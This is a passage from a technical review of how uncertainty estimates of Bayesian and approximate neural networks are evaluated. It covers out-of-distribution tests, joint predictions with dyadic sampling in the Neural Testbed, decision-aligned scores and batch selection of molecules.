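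However, those results favour VIDS over three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data (DUE, SNGP and density uncertainty layers). In a synthetic classification problem with the middle of the input range missing from training, VIDS had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 to 0.099 for the other methods. Its uncertainty was highest in the gap, as intended. It also had the highest accuracy in six image experiments and the lowest or comparable prediction error on three regression tables. The real-data experiments measured only accuracy or prediction error, so they do not show that the uncertainty estimates improved. They also did not include deep ensembles or HMC.

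Slavutsky and Blei argue that distance from the training data alone does not determine whether a shift will harm predictions. This is a useful objection to the case for the RBF kernel, which treats distance as the ideal basis for uncertainty. In their one-dimensional example, a classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes can still predict well at distant inputs, while one trained only at the extremes may fail in the middle.

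### Confident networks and undecided Gaussian processes

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six classifiers on two-dimensional data with known true class probabilities everywhere. Four were neural: an ensemble, an ensemble whose loss encourages conflict, evidential deep learning and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were nonparametric: a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the joint density of inputs and classes. The two main data sets each had two classes that overlapped near the centre, with one class spreading further out than the other.

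All six were reasonably well calibrated within the training distribution. Most of the data lay within about 30 units of the centre, and the OOD inputs lay at radii of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. On the OOD inputs, the ReLU networks generally gave one class a probability near 1, with almost no uncertainty, while the Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty. The mixture model was also uncertain, but its probabilities moved away from 0.5 as the training set grew, which Grefsrud and colleagues suspect is a numerical problem.

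They count the networks' behaviour as a failure, since nothing in the data supports such confidence. But under the distributions that generated the data, the wider class has a probability above 99.999% at each of these radii. The networks' extreme predictions were therefore right, and the Gaussian process's cautious ones were much too low. If those inputs had labels, NLL would favour the networks.

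A third data set reversed this result. Both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere, but the predictions of both ensembles and of dropout far from the data varied greatly with the training settings and the direction. Evidential deep learning could produce 0.5, but with almost no uncertainty. The Gaussian process also predicted about 0.5, but its uncertainty approached zero everywhere as data accumulated, because fitting the kernel to the data had shrunk the prior variance. Even a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel is therefore uncertain far from the data only if its fitted prior has high variance.

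Replacing ReLUs with tanh units sometimes raised the networks' uncertainty on OOD inputs without reducing accuracy. The study covers three simple data sets and does not include HMC. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

### Separating errors of inference from the choice of prior

An OOD test can still expose bad inference if the results can be compared with a reference posterior for the same model and prior. Foong and colleagues did this when they compared mean-field networks with a Gaussian process. If the reference comes from HMC, its convergence also needs checking, as Sheinkman and Wade's unexplained results showed.

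Without a reference, a tester can keep the model and prior fixed and change only the inference method, so that any systematic difference in uncertainty is due to inference. But a better score need not mean a closer approximation, as Deshpande and colleagues showed for the log-likelihood. Ensembles also score better than HMC on corrupted images without approximating the posterior more closely. OOD AUROC is even less informative, because it depends only on the order of the uncertainties.

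Labels can be used to measure which combination of model, prior and inference predicts best on those inputs. This is usually what a user needs to know. If a method does badly, however, the labels alone do not show whether to improve the approximation or choose another prior, such as EmpCov.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest reversing the usual test by sampling inputs at which the model has low epistemic uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. Their reason is that no collection of OOD data sets can cover everything outside the training distribution. The reversed test could reveal a region of unjustified confidence that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark. But it also treats the density of the training inputs as the standard for uncertainty, so the periodic model would fail because it is confident away from the training data, even though its predictions there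 are correct.

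## Testing several predictions at once without leaving the training distribution

Far from the training data, a model's uncertainty depends heavily on its prior. A tester can also learn more about a posterior while keeping the test inputs within the training distribution, by scoring the model's prediction for several outcomes together. This joint prediction contains information that the separate predictions leave out.

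### Two models of a coin

Suppose that under one model a coin is fair, and under another it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on any single toss, so no score for single tosses can distinguish them. For ten heads in a row, the first model gives a probability of 1/1024 (an NLL of 6.93) and the second gives 1/2 (an NLL of 0.69). If the ten tosses include both heads and tails, the second model gives a probability of zero, so its NLL is infinite.

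For $\tau$ inputs, the joint prediction is

$$p(y_{1:\tau}\mid x_{1:\tau},\mathcal D)=\int\prod_{i=1}^{\tau}p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\;p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

The product is inside the integral because all the outcomes depend on the same unknown weights. The joint NLL equals the total NLL of a model that predicts the outcomes one at a time and updates its posterior after each. After one head, the first coin model still gives another head a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it a probability of 1. The joint score therefore tests how much a model would learn from an outcome.

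Mutual information also distinguishes the two models, since the uncertainty about a toss is all aleatoric in the first and all epistemic in the second. But its calculation doesn't use the outcomes of the tosses, so it cannot show which model is right.

A similar case arises in the two-feature example if method C fixes both weights at their posterior means and raises the noise variance from 1 to 12/11. For any single outcome at a training input, C makes the same prediction as method A, the exact posterior. For ten new outcomes at such inputs, C's expected joint NLL is 0.11 nats higher than A's if A is right, because C treats the outcomes as independent even though they all depend on the same $w_1$.

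### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that tests joint predictions on artificial classification problems. In each problem, a random ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units generated the class probabilities. The inputs had two features, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the training sets had between 1 and 1,000 points. A temperature parameter controlled how noisy the labels were.

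The score compares a method's probability for the test labels, $\hat p$, with the probability from the network that generated them, $p^*$:

$$d^{\tau}=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p^*(y_{1:\tau}\mid x_{1:\tau})}{\hat p(y_{1:\tau}\mid x_{1:\tau})}\right].$$

This is the joint NLL minus a constant that is the same for every method. Osband and colleagues computed it for one test input and for ten drawn independently.

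| Method | Accuracy | ECE | $d^{1}$ | $d^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

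A hypermodel generates a network's weights from a random vector. A prior function is a fixed random network added to each ensemble member so that members still differ where the data do not constrain them. Langevin sampling draws weights from the posterior by adding noise to the training steps. It took far more computation than the other methods.

The first four methods are nearly tied on every score. For a model that treats outcomes as independent, $d^{10}$ should be about ten times $d^1$. The ratio is 10.6 for both the single network and the deep ensemble, so disagreement among the ensemble's members added almost nothing to its joint predictions. The ratio for Langevin sampling is 7.8.

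The ensemble with prior functions had an advantage because its prior functions came from the same process that generated the data. Its lead over the plain ensemble was largest with few training points, when the prior matters most. But Langevin sampling did even better with an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights. The differences in joint scores persisted when Osband and colleagues changed the width or activation function of the generating network.

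### Repeating two inputs

When inputs have many features, testing on ten independently drawn inputs reveals little more than testing on one. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022), explains this with a bag of coins, each with an unknown bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The input is the choice of coin. The table gives the expected joint NLL of ten tosses for the correct model and two wrong ones.

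| Ten tosses | All coins fair | One bias shared by all coins | Separate biases (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different coins | 6.93 | 7.45 | 6.93 |
| One coin ten times | 6.93 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| Two coins five times each | 6.93 | 6.76 | 6.19 |

Only the last row puts the correct model ahead of both others. Independent draws almost always produce the first row, because with 1,000 coins, ten draws have only a 4.4% chance of including a repeat.

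Osband and colleagues proposed dyadic sampling, in which the tester draws two inputs from the training distribution and fills each of the $\tau$ places in the batch with one of them at random. Repeating an input tests whether the model would learn from an outcome there, and including a second input tests whether it would wrongly generalize from that outcome to the other input.

Inputs with continuous features never repeat by chance, but nearby inputs can serve the same purpose when there are few features. In logistic regression with independent standard normal weights, the correlation between the logits at two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them. For normally distributed inputs, the average absolute value of this correlation is 0.64 with two features but only 0.08 with a hundred. Osband and colleagues compared the correct model with one that gives every outcome a probability of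 50%. With five or more features, even 10,000 independently drawn inputs did not produce a twofold difference between the two models' scores, while ten dyadic inputs did.

Dyadic sampling is also a way of choosing evaluation inputs. Each input comes from the training distribution, but independent draws would almost never produce such a combination. Osband and colleagues call the method a heuristic and acknowledge that a model could do well on it and badly on a larger joint test. For Gaussian processes, pairs are enough in principle because the means and pairwise covariances determine the whole distribution.

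When the testbed was extended to 100 features, the joint scores on independent inputs looked like the scores for single predictions, and dyadic sampling separated the methods again. On ten real data sets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and wine ratings, no tuned method was significantly better than a single network on single predictions, but the joint scores under dyadic sampling differed greatly. Across the seven methods, the correlation between testbed and real-data scores was 0.94.

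Unlike the artificial test, the real-data test assumes that labels contain no randomness. Each real input has only one recorded label, so a repeated input has the same label every time. If someone tossed a fair coin once, got heads and copied the result ten times, the two-heads-or-two-tails model would beat the correct one, with a loss of 0.69 against 6.93. Osband and colleagues defend this by pointing to the high accuracy that a single network reaches on these data. The assumption is reasonable for clear digits, but less so for wine ratings, which depend on the tasters.

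Before the testbed appeared, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) argued in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* that joint log-likelihood depends too heavily on the quality of the individual predictions. This objection is strongest for independently drawn inputs in high dimensions, where the correlations are weak. They first adjust each regression model's individual predictions to match those of a reference model, then compare joint likelihoods, so that only the predicted correlations can affect the comparison.

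Joint probabilities are also hard to compute. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) notes that the number of posterior samples needed grows exponentially with the number of labels. A dyadic batch has only two distinct inputs, which should reduce this problem. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses dyadic batches of ten and reports that this size seems to work well.

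### Joint predictions and decisions

Suppose someone receives a reward for each head and can choose between a fair coin and a second coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Predictions for single tosses give no reason to prefer either coin, because both have the same chance of heads. The best plan over ten tosses is to toss the second coin first, keep it if it shows heads and otherwise switch to the fair one. This produces 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone.

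Joint predictions can matter even when nobody learns between choices. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of recommending two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. Each type is almost certain to like one of the first two films and dislike the other. The third and fourth films each have a 73% chance of being liked by one type and a 50% chance with the other, for an average of 62%. Ranking the films by their individual predictions selects the third and fourth, leaving a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither. Recommending the first two almost guarantees that the viewer likes one.

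Wen and colleagues also proved that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a decision based on an approximate joint prediction loses at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in expected reward, where KL is the average divergence of the approximation from the exact posterior's joint prediction. The bound is loose. If Langevin sampling were exact, the deep ensemble's divergence in the testbed would be 0.41 nats, and the bound would allow a loss of 0.90, when the largest possible loss is 1.

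Their second theorem concerns repeated choices among $K$ actions. Regret is the total reward lost by not knowing the best action from the start. If the error of the joint predictions never exceeds $\epsilon$, a version of Thompson sampling has an expected regret over $T$ steps of at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\log K}+\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\right)T.$$

Thompson sampling draws one plausible model from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. With $K=10$ actions and $\tau=10$, the theorem's term $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ is 2.2 per step, which exceeds the largest possible loss per step. Reducing it to 0.1 would take $\tau=5{,}000$. The theorem therefore supports using joint predictions in general, but not the specific choice of $\tau=10$.

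The evidence for testing ten predictions at once comes from experiments. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues used six of their methods for Thompson sampling among up to 1,000 actions. Regret after 50,000 steps was highly correlated with $d^{10}$ but not significantly correlated with $d^1$. The hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions had much better joint scores than the other four methods, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between these two groups. The rewards also came from the same kind of random network as the test problems.

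### Choosing batches of molecules

Drug developers make and test molecules in batches. A batch of similar molecules is risky because they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose two molecules each have a predicted strength with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected strength of the stronger one is 0.56 if the two are independent, but 0 if they are perfectly correlated.

In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) chose batches by their expected maximum. They used an epinet, a small network that is attached to a larger one and turns random vectors into different plausible functions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) had reported that epinets gave better joint predictions on the testbed with less computation. Wang-Henderson and colleagues tried three prior functions: a linear one, one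 built from random waves, and one pretrained on samples from a transformed Gaussian process. On artificial functions, the three had similar NLL for single predictions, but under dyadic sampling the pretrained prior had the best joint NLL and the linear one had the worst.

The main test was a search for molecules that inhibit EGFR, a protein targeted by cancer drugs. The pool held 46,000 compounds, and each method chose 25 compounds per round for 50 rounds. The table gives the average strength of the ten best compounds found, as a fraction of the maximum in the pool.

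| Method | Strength after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 |
| Highest predictions, no uncertainty | 0.869 |
| Linear prior | 0.897 |
| Random-wave prior | 0.904 |
| Pretrained prior | 0.913 |

The epinets needed up to five times fewer rounds than the method without uncertainty to find an equally strong compound. This does not show how much joint predictions helped, because no method in the comparison used only single-compound uncertainty. The comparison between priors is more informative, since the selection rule stayed the same and priors with better joint scores gave better results. But only 13,201 of the compounds had real measurements. The researchers labelled the other 71% with a transformed Gaussian process much like the one used for pretraining, and this similarity favours the pretrained prior.

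A second test used 50,000 measured compounds from a private library and only the linear prior. Choosing batches by joint predictions again beat choosing the highest predictions. Performance fell as the researchers cut the number of model samples from 5,000 to 10. Getting thousands of samples from an ordinary deep ensemble would be difficult, because each one requires its own trained network.

### Matching the score to the decision

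*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) calls a score decision-aligned if it ranks predictions by their average usefulness over a family of decisions, under some weighting of those decisions.

Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the predicted probability of disease exceeds $c$, where $c$ is the harm of needless treatment as a share of the combined harm of needless treatment and missed disease. NLL is decision-aligned here because it adds up the doctor's losses over all values of $c$, with weight $1/(c(1-c))$. It therefore gives $c=0.01$ about 25 times as much weight as $c=0.5$, although at such extremes treating everyone may be nearly as good as using the prediction. The Brier score weights every $c$ equally, accuracy counts only $c=0.5$, and ECE doesn't correspond to any weighting.

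Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weights $\pi(\theta)$ explicitly and scoring a model by

$$-\int U_\theta(f,y)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $U_\theta$ is the usefulness of the predictions $f$ for the decision $\theta$, given the outcomes $y$. Lower scores are better. They tested this on a wind farm that bids in the electricity market only when its forecast is certain enough. The median rank correlation with the actual payoff was −0.16 for NLL, −0.24 for ECE and 0.16 for the new scores. A correlation of 0.16 means that the score puts about 58% of pairs of models in the right order. For the two new scores, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile also included negative values, so the case study is weaker support than the summary's claim of consistent alignment suggests.

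These scores evaluate one predictive distribution per input, so the two coin models score equally. This is correct for a bet on a single toss, but not for a choice that allows learning or for a batch. Schneider and colleagues restrict their work to single predictions and criticise the testbed's decision problems as artificial. A decision-aligned score for choosing molecules would need a usefulness function that depends on the joint prediction for the batch, and evaluation inputs that resemble the available molecules.

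### Inputs that the training distribution never produces

In the two-feature example, methods A and B give the same joint prediction for any number of outcomes at inputs with $x_2=0$. Wen and colleagues show that the joint error approaches the full error in the posterior as $\tau$ grows, under certain conditions, including that the input distribution covers every possible input.

The testbed's normally distributed inputs meet this condition, but MNIST digits do not. Their corner pixels are always black, so a joint test on ordinary digits cannot detect the random weights that made HMC fail on noisy digits. A tester could compute joint scores on corrupted digits, but would then have to choose the corruptions. Noise images cannot be used instead, because joint NLL also requires labels.

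Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that no prediction of an outcome from an input can show whether the input belongs to the model's domain. In their experiment with a five-network ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for house numbers than for ordinary test photographs. They propose modelling the inputs as well:

$$p(x,y\mid\mathcal D)=p(x\mid\mathcal D)\,p(y\mid x,\mathcal D).$$

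They also call this a joint distribution, but it covers an input and its outcome instead of several outcomes. A low $p(x\mid\mathcal D)$ would mark an input as unfamiliar even if every network in the ensemble made the same confident prediction. This requires a good model of the inputs, which is hard to obtain for images. For example, some generative models fail on images of house numbers.
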